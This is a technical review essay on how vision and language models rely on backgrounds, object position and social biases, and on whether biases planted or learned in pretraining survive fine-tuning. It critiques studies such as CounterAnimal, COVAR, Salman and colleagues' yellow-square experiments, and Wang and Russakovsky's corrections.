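Researchers still use the original split. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal features, trains on the common photographs and tests on the uncommon ones. Some of the drop in accuracy between the two groups may have causes other than background.

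### Classifying mistakes by what the model used

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find the cause of each mistake. Their method divides an image into small patches and groups those with similar features, so that one cluster might cover an animal's body and another the water around it. It then blocks CLIP's access to one cluster at a time and measures how much worse the image matches a caption. If the match is *s* for the whole image and *s*ₖ without cluster *k*, the importance of the cluster is

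*w*ₖ = (*s* − *s*ₖ) / (the sum of these drops over all clusters)

A segmentation program marks the object and the background. If the regions that support the wrong answer overlap mainly with the background, the mistake counts as a background error.

They applied this to a CLIP ViT-B/16 model, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The method attributed 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively, to the background. They call these proportions nearly identical and conclude that the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on background.

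The proportions seem to be shares of the mistakes, not of all photographs. The team also put 60.4% of CounterAnimal cases down to confusion between similar-looking classes, which would be impossible as a share of all photographs, since the model got fewer than half of them wrong. As shares of all photographs, the background errors are:

easy: 32.1% × 0.0623 = 2.0%

hard: 46.6% × 0.0726 = 3.4%

Background errors are therefore about 70% more frequent in the hard photographs, but they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point increase in mistakes, or about a tenth. Removing the background had closed over 40% of the gap for the ViT-L/14 model.

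The two experiments used different CLIP models, but the attribution method may also miss some effects of background. It explains why an image matches the wrong caption, but not why that caption scored higher than the right one. Suppose a polar bear's body gives 5 units of evidence for "polar bear" and 4.5 for "brown bear", and the grass around it adds 1 unit for "brown bear". The model answers "brown bear" because it scores 5.5 to 5. Most of the evidence for that answer comes from the animal, so the error would be classed as a confusion between similar classes, even though the model would have been right without the grass. Comparing each region's effect on both captions would catch such cases.

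### Generated backgrounds and the effects of editing

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a replacement for CounterAnimal in which the same object appears on many backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, slugs, stoves and submarines. An image-editing model, Emu2, then put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track, producing 33,000 pictures.

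CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.78 points less accurate on these pictures than on the original photographs, averaged over the classes. Accuracy fell little or not at all for three classes, including chimpanzees and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs and two other classes.

Some of CLIP's mistakes must come from the background. Grouping its answers by setting showed that railway tracks often led it to name a train, whatever the object was. It labelled a barn spider in one beach picture as a crab.

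But the 23.78-point difference is between edited and unedited pictures. The team told Emu2 to change only the background, but a generative model may still alter an object's texture or small details, which could easily remove what distinguishes a slug or a lizard from similar species. There is no control in which Emu2 edits a photograph to give the object an ordinary background.

The team's classification of mistakes suggests that other causes matter. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds. The team classed 15.6% of those mistakes as background errors, which amounts to 7.5% of all the pictures. Even if the original photographs had produced no background errors, that would explain less than a third of the drop. The true share may be higher, because the method can miss cases where the background affects which of several similar classes the model chooses.

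COVAR already contains pictures that could help separate the effect of the editing from the effect of the background. Some of the 20 settings are normal for some of the classes, such as a savanna for a zebra, an ocean for a shark or a railway track for a locomotive. If accuracy also falls on those pictures, the editing is the likely cause. The difference in accuracy between normal and strange settings, both edited by Emu2, would better measure the background's effect. Averaging over several classes would be important, since Emu2 may draw some settings better than others.

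### Small objects and objects in corners

COVAR also includes versions with the scenery extended around the object, so that the object takes up less of the picture. On these, CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of its errors attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. As a share of all pictures, background errors rose from about 7% to 25%.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) studied object size and position with a better control. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs along rectangular boxes and filled the holes with generated scenery. They then shrank the objects and pasted them onto either their own filled-in backgrounds or random ones from other photographs. Every picture is a composite, including those with the object's own background. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, which scored 85.9% on the original photographs.

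| Share of picture in the box | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

When the object was in the centre, a random background lowered accuracy by 12 points at the largest object size and 39 at the smallest. Even the largest objects were small for ImageNet, where the average bounding box fills about half the picture, so a background test on typical ImageNet photographs would probably find a weaker effect.

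Fatima and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on background when an object is small and far from the centre. Their figures for this model support the claim about size better than the claim about position. Moving an object to the corner lowered accuracy on both kinds of background, but it widened the accuracy gap between them by only 3 percentage points at the largest size and narrowed it by 4 at the smallest. Comparing the odds of a correct answer instead of percentage points gives almost the same result.

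The control isn't perfect, because each box includes a strip of the object's old surroundings. The strip roughly matches the object's own background but forms a visible rectangle on a random one. It may also help the model by showing some of the right scenery. When the team cut along the object's outline instead, the gap for the largest centred objects rose from 12 to 25 points. They found that this method often damaged small or thin objects such as insects, and the damage may also have made the background more influential.

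Modern training did not reduce the effect of backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained with heavily altered photographs was more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images than one with basic training (80.3% against 76.1%). But for the largest centred objects, its accuracy gap between the objects' own backgrounds and random ones was 28 points, compared with 19 for the model with basic training.

### Showing only the background

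Researchers can remove the object instead of the background and test whether a model still names it. Fatima and colleagues filled in the objects in ImageNet's validation photographs and ran ConvNeXt-Base on the edited images. The model could often still identify classes such as snorkel, volleyball and geyser, but rarely dog breeds. Classes with smaller and less central objects tended to be easier to guess from the background, although the correlation was weak. Some objects had no bounding box and so stayed in the picture, which would raise the scores of their classes.

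As with any cue shown alone, a high score here doesn't show how much the background matters when the object is visible too.

The farm and plant study by Dalal and colleagues, a recent background-only test, shows how unbalanced classes can make networks appear to rely almost entirely on background. WeedCrop is a collection of 2,822 field photographs in two classes, crop and weed. Their fine-tuned networks scored 92.2% on whole photographs and 91.1% on small patches that showed mostly background. When the team balanced the two classes, two of the four networks, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, fell to 50% accuracy on the patches, and their precision averaged about 25% across the two classes. Precision is the share of a network's answers for a class that are correct. A network that gives the same answer for every patch would get these scores, with 50% precision for the class it always names and 0%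 for the other.

On the unbalanced test set, these two networks' patch accuracy should therefore equal the share of the more common class. That share is between 85.6% and 92.4%, the range the team report, so the 92.2% on whole photographs may be little better than always naming the more common class. The other two networks, DenseNet121 and VGG16, stayed above chance on the balanced patches, so they had probably learned something from the soil or the surrounding plants. Results were similarly mixed on Cassava, a set of leaf-disease photographs in five classes. After balancing, ResNet50V2 still did clearly better than chance on some patches, while DenseNet121 and VGG16 fell to about chance on most measures.

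## Biases planted before fine-tuning

A researcher can test whether fine-tuned networks, such as those of Dalal and colleagues, inherit biases from pretraining by planting a bias in the source data. She trains two source models in the same way on the same photographs, but for one model she adds a marker, such as a coloured square, to the pictures of one class. She then fine-tunes both models on the same target dataset, which does not contain the marker, and tests them on images with the marker added. If the marker's effect on the two models differs by more than the usual variation between training runs, the marker in the source data caused the difference.

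A bias that wasn't planted is harder to trace to pretraining. Suppose an ImageNet model fine-tuned on bird photographs relies on background, while a model trained from scratch on the same photographs does not. Pretraining made the difference, but the bias may still have come from the bird photographs, because the pretrained model may just be better at recognizing scenery and so have learned which backgrounds go with which birds. *From Global to Local* (2025) and similar work study correlations across many ready-made pretrained models, which leave a similar doubt because the models differ in many ways at once.

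### Why training on new images can leave a bias in place

Salman and colleagues use a linear classifier to show how a planted bias could survive. An image is a list of numbers *x*, with a label *y* of 1 or 0. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *w*·*x*. It converts the score to a probability with σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The logistic loss for one image is:

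ℓ = −*y* log σ(*w*·*x*) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − σ(*w*·*x*))

Because the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), the gradient of the loss simplifies to:

∇ℓ = (σ(*w*·*x*) − *y*) *x*

Training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights. The part in brackets is a single number, so each step moves the weights along the direction of a target image. After any number of steps on *n* target images, the weights are:

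*w*(final) = *w*(source) + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ

The numbers *c* depend on the course of training. Now take a direction *u* at right angles to every target image, so that *u*·*x*ᵢ = 0 for all of them. All the added terms vanish:

*w*(final)·*u* = *w*(source)·*u*

At least one such direction *u* exists whenever there are fewer target images than numbers in each image. If the marker in the source data lies along *u*, training on the target data does not change how strongly the classifier responds to it.

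Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose source training ends at weights (1, 2), and the second number in each image measures the marker. The target images are (1, 0), with label 1, and (−1, 0), with label 0. At the start σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, so the gradient for each image is (−0.27, 0). Both images push the first weight up and leave the second alone. Say training stops at (5, 2), where the classifier gives each target image the right label with a probability of 99.3%. A new image (−1, 3) should get label 0, and without the marker it would score −5. With the marker, it scores:

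5 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = +1

The unchanged second weight has turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Held-out target images would not reveal the problem because they do not vary along the second axis.

With longer training, the classifier would eventually get this image right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, the logistic loss keeps the weights growing without limit, roughly as the logarithm of training time, so the starting weights become negligible. In the example, the second weight stays at 2, but the classifier gets the new image right once the first weight passes 6. With very small steps, that takes about 2.7 times as long as reaching 5. For an image with twice as much of the marker, (−1, 6), the first weight has to pass 12, which takes about 400 times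 as long as reaching 6. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, would also reduce the second weight.

Full fine-tuning changes many layers at once, but part of the argument still applies. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proved that in a network with two linear layers, fine-tuning does not change the features of any input direction at right angles to the target images, although the last layer can still change how much those features affect the output. In the paper's experiments on deep networks, fine-tuning changed the features of images resembling the target data more than those of unfamiliar images.

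Kumar and colleagues studied how fine-tuning can lose good pretrained features. Compared with retraining only the last layer, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy on familiar data from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar data from 66% to 59%. Training the last layer first and then the whole network did better on both kinds of data, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning. If the pretrained features contain a bias, this method would presumably preserve it too.

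### A yellow square on photographs of dogs

Salman and colleagues borrowed their main design from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and relabels them as one class. They added a small yellow square to some photographs in ImageNet's 118 dog classes but kept the original labels. They trained one ResNet-18 on this version of ImageNet and another on the ordinary version, then adapted both to a range of target datasets that did not contain the square.

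They measure the share of correct answers that become wrong when the square appears on a test image. A square can cause mistakes just by covering part of an object, so the model with the clean source is an essential control.

With fixed-feature transfer, the square changed more predictions in the model that had been pretrained on images containing it, across all the target datasets. Full fine-tuning produced the same effect, but a smaller one. The team repeated the experiment with several other architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and the bias again carried over through fixed features. But under full fine-tuning, the square affected all of these architectures less than ResNet-18, the unusually susceptible network behind the main results.

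The linear example doesn't fully explain these results. ResNet-18 passes only 512 features to its last layer, and the team's target datasets have between 2,040 and 75,750 training images, so there may be no direction in which the target features do not vary at all, though the weights would still change slowly in directions where the features vary very little. Fixed-feature transfer also discards the source model's last layer, which linked the square to the answer "dog", so the bias must carry over through features that react to the square. A new last layer might give those features weight for another reason, such as recognizing yellow petals, and the square would then push answers towards yellow flowers.

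This could also explain why, to the team's surprise, adding the square to more dog photographs made the source model more sensitive to it but made no consistent difference to the adapted models. Even a small share of marked photographs was enough for the bias to transfer. Salman and colleagues conclude that the strength of the link between marker and label doesn't affect transfer, but they varied only how common the square was. Every square was on a dog, so it predicted "dog" perfectly however often it appeared. Putting some squares on cats and cars would test whether the bias transfers less when the marker is less reliable.

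The team then tried to remove the bias by balancing the target data. They added the square to target images at random across all classes, so that it did not predict the class. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but retraining the last layer did not remove it completely. Giving little weight in the last layer to the features that the square disturbs can reduce the square's effect, but this lowers accuracy if those features also help to tell the classes apart.

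### People with dogs, and old men

Natural cues are harder to separate from the object than a yellow square is. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues used photographs of cats and dogs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. In the biased source dataset, people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats, while a control source dataset had no people. The target dataset had 485 cats and 485 dogs, also without people. After either kind of transfer, the model pretrained on the biased source was highly sensitive to people in images. The model pretrained on the control source was slightly sensitive too, although its training images contained no people, perhaps because other objects in them tend to appear alongside people.

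The target photographs contained no people, so fine-tuning on them put no pressure on the model to unlearn the link. Another experiment applied that pressure by fine-tuning a model to tell young faces from old ones in celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection.

| Source dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Control | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

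The team fine-tuned both source models on three target datasets of 10,000 faces each, in which women made up 100%, 80% or 50%. In each dataset, each gender had as many young faces as old ones, so gender did not predict age. The model with the biased source remained more sensitive to gender than the one with the control source, with both kinds of transfer and on all three datasets.

Balancing the target data and retraining every layer removed the effect of the yellow square but only part of the effect of gender. A network can probably stop using a detector for yellow squares without performing worse. Features that respond to hair or skin may help it predict both gender and age, so fine-tuning would be less likely to remove them. The source and target tasks were also the same, which is unusual in transfer learning and may have helped the bias persist.

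### Patterns already present in ImageNet

Salman and colleagues also tested whether biases that nobody had planted would transfer. They chose patterns that are associated with one ImageNet class and easy to draw over any picture, including a yellow disc for "tennis ball" and a wire mesh for "chain-link fence". Adding either pattern to ImageNet photographs shifted the source model's predictions towards the matching class.

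The team then added the patterns to test images from CIFAR-10, which has neither class. Models adapted from ImageNet, by either method, predicted some of the ten classes far more often than others. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still predicted all ten almost equally often. The team found similar results for the mesh on photographs of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and for the disc on several target datasets, including one of aircraft.

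Training on CIFAR-10 images alone evidently does not make a network react this way, so the reaction comes from pretraining. Whether ImageNet's tennis balls and fences in particular cause it is less certain, because a pretrained network might react strongly to many bold shapes, including some that match no ImageNet class. Removing all the tennis balls from ImageNet and pretraining again would settle this, because the two source models would then differ only in the suspected cause. The even spread of the scratch-trained models' answers shows that the pattern did not push them towards one class, but it could still have caused them to make more mistakes, spread evenly over the classes.

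*Mark My Words* (2023) discusses another natural bias, a link in ImageNet between watermarks in Chinese characters and the class "carton". It cites earlier evidence that networks remain sensitive to the watermarks after fine-tuning. As a remedy, it proposes removing the features that react most to watermarks before adapting the network, which had a negligible effect on performance.

### Correcting inherited bias with the fine-tuning data

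Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that bias can carry over, but concluded that modest changes to the target data can correct it. They always retrained every layer of a ResNet-50 and studied bias in two senses.

Bias here can mean a spurious correlation between the thing to be recognized and a sensitive attribute such as gender. For example, a model might learn to associate bags under the eyes with men. Wang and Russakovsky measured this as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without eye bags whom the model labels as having them. Bias can also mean underrepresentation, where one form of a thing is missing from the pretraining data. A model that has seen soap only in pump bottles may do badly on bars of soap.

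One experiment tried to plant a correlation by pretraining a model to classify CelebA faces by gender. Three control models were pretrained to recognize hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. All four were then fine-tuned on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. The gender model ended up no more biased than the most biased control for seven attributes, but more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags.

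Inherited bias tended to be larger when an attribute was strongly associated with gender in the target data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. Both effects were statistically significant, although the analysis used only 22 observations.

More fine-tuning data usually narrowed the gap in bias between the gender model and the control. The two became equally biased at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags. In a test with COCO objects, however, the gap between the two source models grew when the fine-tuning data increased from 1,000 to 10,000 images. Wang and Russakovsky had chosen photographs in which the objects were strongly linked to gender, and they suggest that the extra images rewarded the model for keeping that link.

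They tested the correction on existing pretrained models, including MoCo, which learned its features without labels. For eye bags, they built a target dataset with equal numbers of men and women, but women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. They then raised that share in the fine-tuning data, either by using different images or by giving existing ones more weight, and left the test set at 20%. The table gives the results for MoCo. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random face with eye bags above a random face without them, and the gap is how much higher the false positive rate was for men than for women.

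| Women among people with eye bags | AUC, different images | Gap, different images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

A shift from 20% to 30% thus removed about two-fifths of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning on only 128 images required larger changes to the data. On COCO photographs of chairs, moving from 20% to 40% reduced the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 for a model pretrained on scenes, while its AUC stayed at 0.84.

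These results show that the composition of the target data strongly influences bias, but not how much of the removed bias came from pretraining. The target data were already skewed before the correction, so a model could have learned the link between men and eye bags during fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat the correction with the model they had pretrained on gender, which would have shown whether the same small change also removes a planted correlation.

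Their experiments on underrepresentation test the correction on planted biases. They treated pairs of CelebA attributes as two forms of one class, such as blond and brown hair for "light hair", and pretrained one model on each form. After fine-tuning on 128 images in which both forms were equally common, the model that had not seen a form in pretraining scored 0.124 lower in AUC on that form than the model that had. With 1,024 images, the gap shrank to 0.036.

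They then made the missing form rare in the target data, at 10% of the positive images, and tried to correct the bias by raising the form's share to 30%. The disadvantaged model at 30% matched the other model at 10% in 6 of 12 pairs with 128 images, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

A more realistic version used Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of household objects. A model pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on 128 images, about 13 from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO. It had the right object among its top five predictions for 8.4% of Dollar Street photographs. A model pretrained on GeoDE, another geographically diverse collection, reached 13.1% with the same mix. Doubling the Dollar Street images to about 26 raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%. The GeoDE model would presumably have improved too, but adding a dozen or so relevant photographs evidently mattered more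 than the choice between ImageNet and GeoDE for pretraining.

### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

Wang and Russakovsky think their results are more encouraging than those of Salman and colleagues probably because the earlier team froze most of the network. This is consistent with the yellow square experiment, in which the square stopped having an effect after full fine-tuning on balanced data. But in the experiment on age and gender, the earlier team also retrained every layer, on 10,000 balanced faces, and still found a difference between the two source models.

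Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In the eye-bag and chair experiments, Wang and Russakovsky looked for a smaller gap between women and men at about the same accuracy. Salman and colleagues looked for any remaining difference from a model whose source data had no planted bias. A correction can meet the first standard but fail the second, which is stricter. The first may be enough for someone who only wants a less biased classifier, and changing a few hundred target images takes much less work than pretraining again.

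The source tasks also differed. Wang and Russakovsky's model with the planted bias had learned to classify gender before it was fine-tuned on a different task. Salman and colleagues' model had already learned to judge age partly by gender, and fine-tuning had to undo that. Pretraining a model to judge age with a planted link to gender, then fine-tuning it to detect eye bags, would help show how much this difference matters.

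### Related evidence from recent studies

Few researchers have repeated these experiments with images. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says bias transfer has been studied mostly in language models and names Salman and colleagues as the only exception in computer vision, but it overlooks Wang and Russakovsky. Several recent papers test parts of the question, usually without planting a bias in the source data.

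Some studies find that pretraining protects against bias. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a ResNet-18 was trained to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which the animals' colour also predicted the label. It relied on colour when trained from scratch, but relied more on the animal when it started from ImageNet weights, probably because it had already learned to recognize cats and dogs from ImageNet. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also concludes that features learned from clean data make a network more robust to shortcuts in the target data. The effect on differences between groups of people is less consistent. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that ImageNet weights generally raised overall performance but did not reliably narrow the gap between groups.

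The choice of pretraining dataset can also affect how easily a model later picks up a bias that the dataset itself doesn't contain. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared ImageNet with RadImageNet, a collection of medical images, as starting points for classifying chest X-rays and CT scans. The two gave similar accuracy, but models that started from ImageNet were much more likely to rely on misleading cues in the target data.

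Medical images also provide a harder test of balancing. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on photographs of skin lesions, then fine-tuned all layers on a smaller set balanced by skin tone or gender. They measured bias by how much error rates differed between groups. For a ResNet-50, balancing left the skin-tone figure at 0.16 on one test collection and raised it from 0.113 to 0.141 on another. The gender figure fell from 0.031 to 0.022 on one collection and barely changed on another. Their own method, which penalizes unequal error rates and concentrates changes on the weights that contribute most to the bias, reduced the two skin-tone figures to 0.096 and 0.064. The test photographs came from different collections than the training photographs, so dataset shift may explain some of the gaps that remained after balancing.

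*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) tracks one attention head in an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer through fine-tuning. An attention head controls how strongly different parts of an image feed into the next step of the computation. Before fine-tuning, this head gave far more weight to the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, than to the lungs on 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After full fine-tuning, it still did so on 121 of those 123.

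A feature can survive fine-tuning without affecting a classifier's answers, though Muhumuza and Kalenzi present this one as a shortcut that fine-tuning fails to remove. Disabling the head in a fine-tuned X-ray classifier changed 4.9% of the diagnoses on the affected images and 5.2% on the others. Disabling it together with two other suspect heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They infer that additional heads must carry the same information, but the results fit equally well with a classifier that makes little use of the text. They had made versions of the X-rays with the corner painted over to look like tissue, but used them only to measure attention. Running the classifier on those versions would show whether the text affects its diagnoses.

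## Comparisons of models before and after adaptation

Researchers who download a pretrained model usually can't retrain it with and without a suspected bias. They can still measure the bias in several existing models, adapt each model in the same way and measure again. If bias carries over, the models that were most biased before adaptation should also be the most biased afterwards. These comparisons study biases that real models already have, but they lack the control of experiments that introduce a bias deliberately.

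### What a correlation can show

A correlation measures how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (in opposite directions). It does not measure how much bias remains after adaptation. Suppose the error rates of three models are 10, 20 and 30 percentage points higher for women than for men, and adaptation shrinks these gaps to 1, 2 and 3 points. The correlation is 1, although adaptation removed 90% of the bias. If the gaps are 19, 20 and 21 points before adaptation and 20, 21 and 19 afterwards, the correlation is −0.5, although no gap changed by more than 2 points.

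Noise also weakens a correlation. If the reliability of a measure is the correlation between two repeats of it on the same models, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

With a reliability of 0.5 for both measures, even a perfect relationship would show up as a correlation of only 0.5.

A high correlation between bias before and after adaptation does not prove that pretraining caused the later bias. Text from the web and a collection of online biographies may both describe surgeons mostly as men, so a model trained only on the biographies would learn the same association. Ruling this out requires a comparison with a model trained from scratch on the target data.

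### Social bias in CLIP

*From Global to Local* compares 29 CLIP models that differ in size and amount of training data. One of its measures is how often a model ranks a photograph's correct caption among its top five choices. The more this rate differs between groups of people, such as men and women, the higher the bias score.

The scores depended heavily on which photographs were used. The team used the models' features to sort 4,614 photographs of people into groups. Five groups were common to all 29 models: watermarked pictures, sports, music, people walking and guitars. Ranking the models by gender bias on watermarked pictures gave roughly the same order as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.59. For the other four groups, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant. The fourth least biased model overall was the most biased on photographs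 with guitars. Some of these differences in ranking are probably noise, because the groups could be as small as 100 photographs. If half of those show women, and a model finds the right caption about half the time, the standard error on the gap between men and women is about 10 points.

The team chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, to make a system that could caption pictures and answer questions about them. They kept CLIP and Phi-3 frozen and trained only a small two-layer network between them. Most of the 28 correlations between biases measured before and after adaptation were weak, and none was statistically significant. The strongest, at 0.61, was between ethnicity bias before adaptation and skin-tone bias afterwards.

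Ten models are too few for any one of these tests to be convincing. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time. The 28 tests are more informative together, because about eight should have been significant if all the true correlations were 0.5, though the tests share the same ten models and are not independent. The main scores also ignore direction, since a model that does better on men gets the same score as one that does better on women by the same amount. The team checked direction separately for gender and skin tone, and again found no consistent relationship.

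The team suggests that the adapted models develop similar features, and therefore similar biases, because every connecting network has to produce inputs that suit the same language model. To test this, they calculated how similar the features of every pair of photographs were within each model, then compared these similarities across models. Average agreement between models rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 after.

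This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for any two lists of positive numbers that vary little. For example, if one model gives three pairs of photographs similarity scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.92, and another gives them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.93, the models rank the pairs in opposite orders, but the cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.999. If the connecting network makes all photographs look more alike, measured agreement will rise even if the models still rank the pairs differently. A more direct test would be to train several connecting networks for the same CLIP model that differ only in random seed. If their biases varied as much as those of systems built on different CLIP models, the choice of CLIP model would evidently matter little.

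### Fine-tuned and prompted language models

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) describe the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. This is the idea that social biases a language model learns in pretraining lead to harmful behaviour on a specific task after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the model associated each of 28 occupations with "he" or "she", and how negatively it completed sentences about various social groups.

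These measurements correlated with the biases after fine-tuning, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments. But changing the pretrained model made little difference. After the team applied a method that reduces gender associations in the model's word representations, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon's biography correctly if it used "he". On its own, this result could mean that the method left associations elsewhere in the network. But a model trained only on the biographies, with no pretraining, had biases across occupations that correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, so the biographies were evidently enough to produce nearly the same pattern.

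Pretraining mattered more when the fine-tuning data contained no information about a group. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of terms such as "gay" from the comments used for fine-tuning, the pretrained model's pattern of bias hardly changed, correlating at 0.93 with the original. Without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09. In some cases, reducing a model's bias before adapting it to a task can also reduce its later bias. As evidence, Steed and colleagues cite *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, in which Jin, Barbieri and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to be less biased and then adapted it to other tasks.

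*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) found much closer agreement in models adapted only by changing the prompt. The study used 3,160 sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun referring to one of them. It measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, first by having the model continue a text, then by asking it multiple-choice questions, with or without solved examples. In two Llama models, a Mistral and a Falcon, the correlations between the two formats were at least 0.94. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar et al., 2024), reports correlations of at least 0.92 even when the prompt asked for fair or sexist answers.

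The study didn't change the weights, so it compares the same network prompted in two ways. The amount of bias can also change greatly even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.94, but the average gap between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the team asked multiple-choice questions without examples.

These correlations also differ from those for CLIP because they are calculated across 40 occupations within each model. They show whether a model keeps the same pattern of stereotypes, while the CLIP correlations, calculated across models, show whether the more biased models stay more biased. Both kinds can be calculated from the prompting study's figures. Llama 3 8B had the largest average gap of the four models before prompting but only the third largest after a prompt with three examples, and the rank correlation across the four models is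 0.4. Four models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows that one set of results can produce a high correlation across occupations and a modest one across models.

### Position bias in vision transformers

Bias measured before adaptation can also be compared with bias in models trained from scratch. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, did this for position bias, which is reliance on where in the picture something appears. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and adds a list of numbers to each patch to mark its place. Bruintjes and van Gemert estimate how much these position markers and the image itself each contribute to an answer, by replacing parts of the input in many combinations and recording how the output changes. Their score is:

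position score = contribution of position / (contribution of position + contribution of image)

One test of the score used small pictures placed in the corners of a larger frame. Some classes always appeared in the same corner and others in a random one. As expected, the score was higher for the classes with a fixed corner. It was low for models trained on satellite images, where position carries no information, and high for models trained on photographs of house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit. The high score for house numbers is not a fault, because position is a legitimate cue in that task.

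A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored about 0.2 for position bias. This is fairly low but higher than the scores of models trained on satellite images, possibly because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Pretrained models fine-tuned on other datasets relied on position slightly less than models of the same design trained on those datasets from scratch. So pretraining on a dataset with some position bias did not add to the bias of the adapted models.

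The difference is too small to show that pretraining reduces position bias. Bruintjes and van Gemert trained each of these models only once, so the difference could come from chance variation between training runs. They also averaged the score only over correctly classified images. The fine-tuned models were much more accurate, so their averages include images that the other models got wrong.

### ImageNet and medical images as starting points

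Medical scans look very different from ImageNet's photographs, so several teams have asked whether medical images are a better source dataset. In *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023) fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks pretrained on either ImageNet or the medical dataset RadImageNet on seven medical tasks. The two sets of networks performed similarly. Their AUCs differed by at most 0.033 on six tasks, and on the seventh, detecting cancer in lymph-node tissue, the ImageNet networks scored 0.054 higher.

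The two networks had very different internal features. The team looked for combinations of features in one network that varied together with combinations in the other. By this measure, the networks were less alike after fine-tuning on the same images than before, and their later layers were about as different from each other as from those of an untrained network. But the fine-tuned networks tended to make mistakes on the same images. If two networks are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The fine-tuned networks were both right or both wrong more often than this calculation predicts for their accuracies.

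The CLIP team proposed that fine-tuning on the same data made their models' features converge, but the medical results show that this does not always happen. The two findings may be compatible, because the CLIP systems all had to fit one frozen language model, while the medical networks' features had no external constraint.

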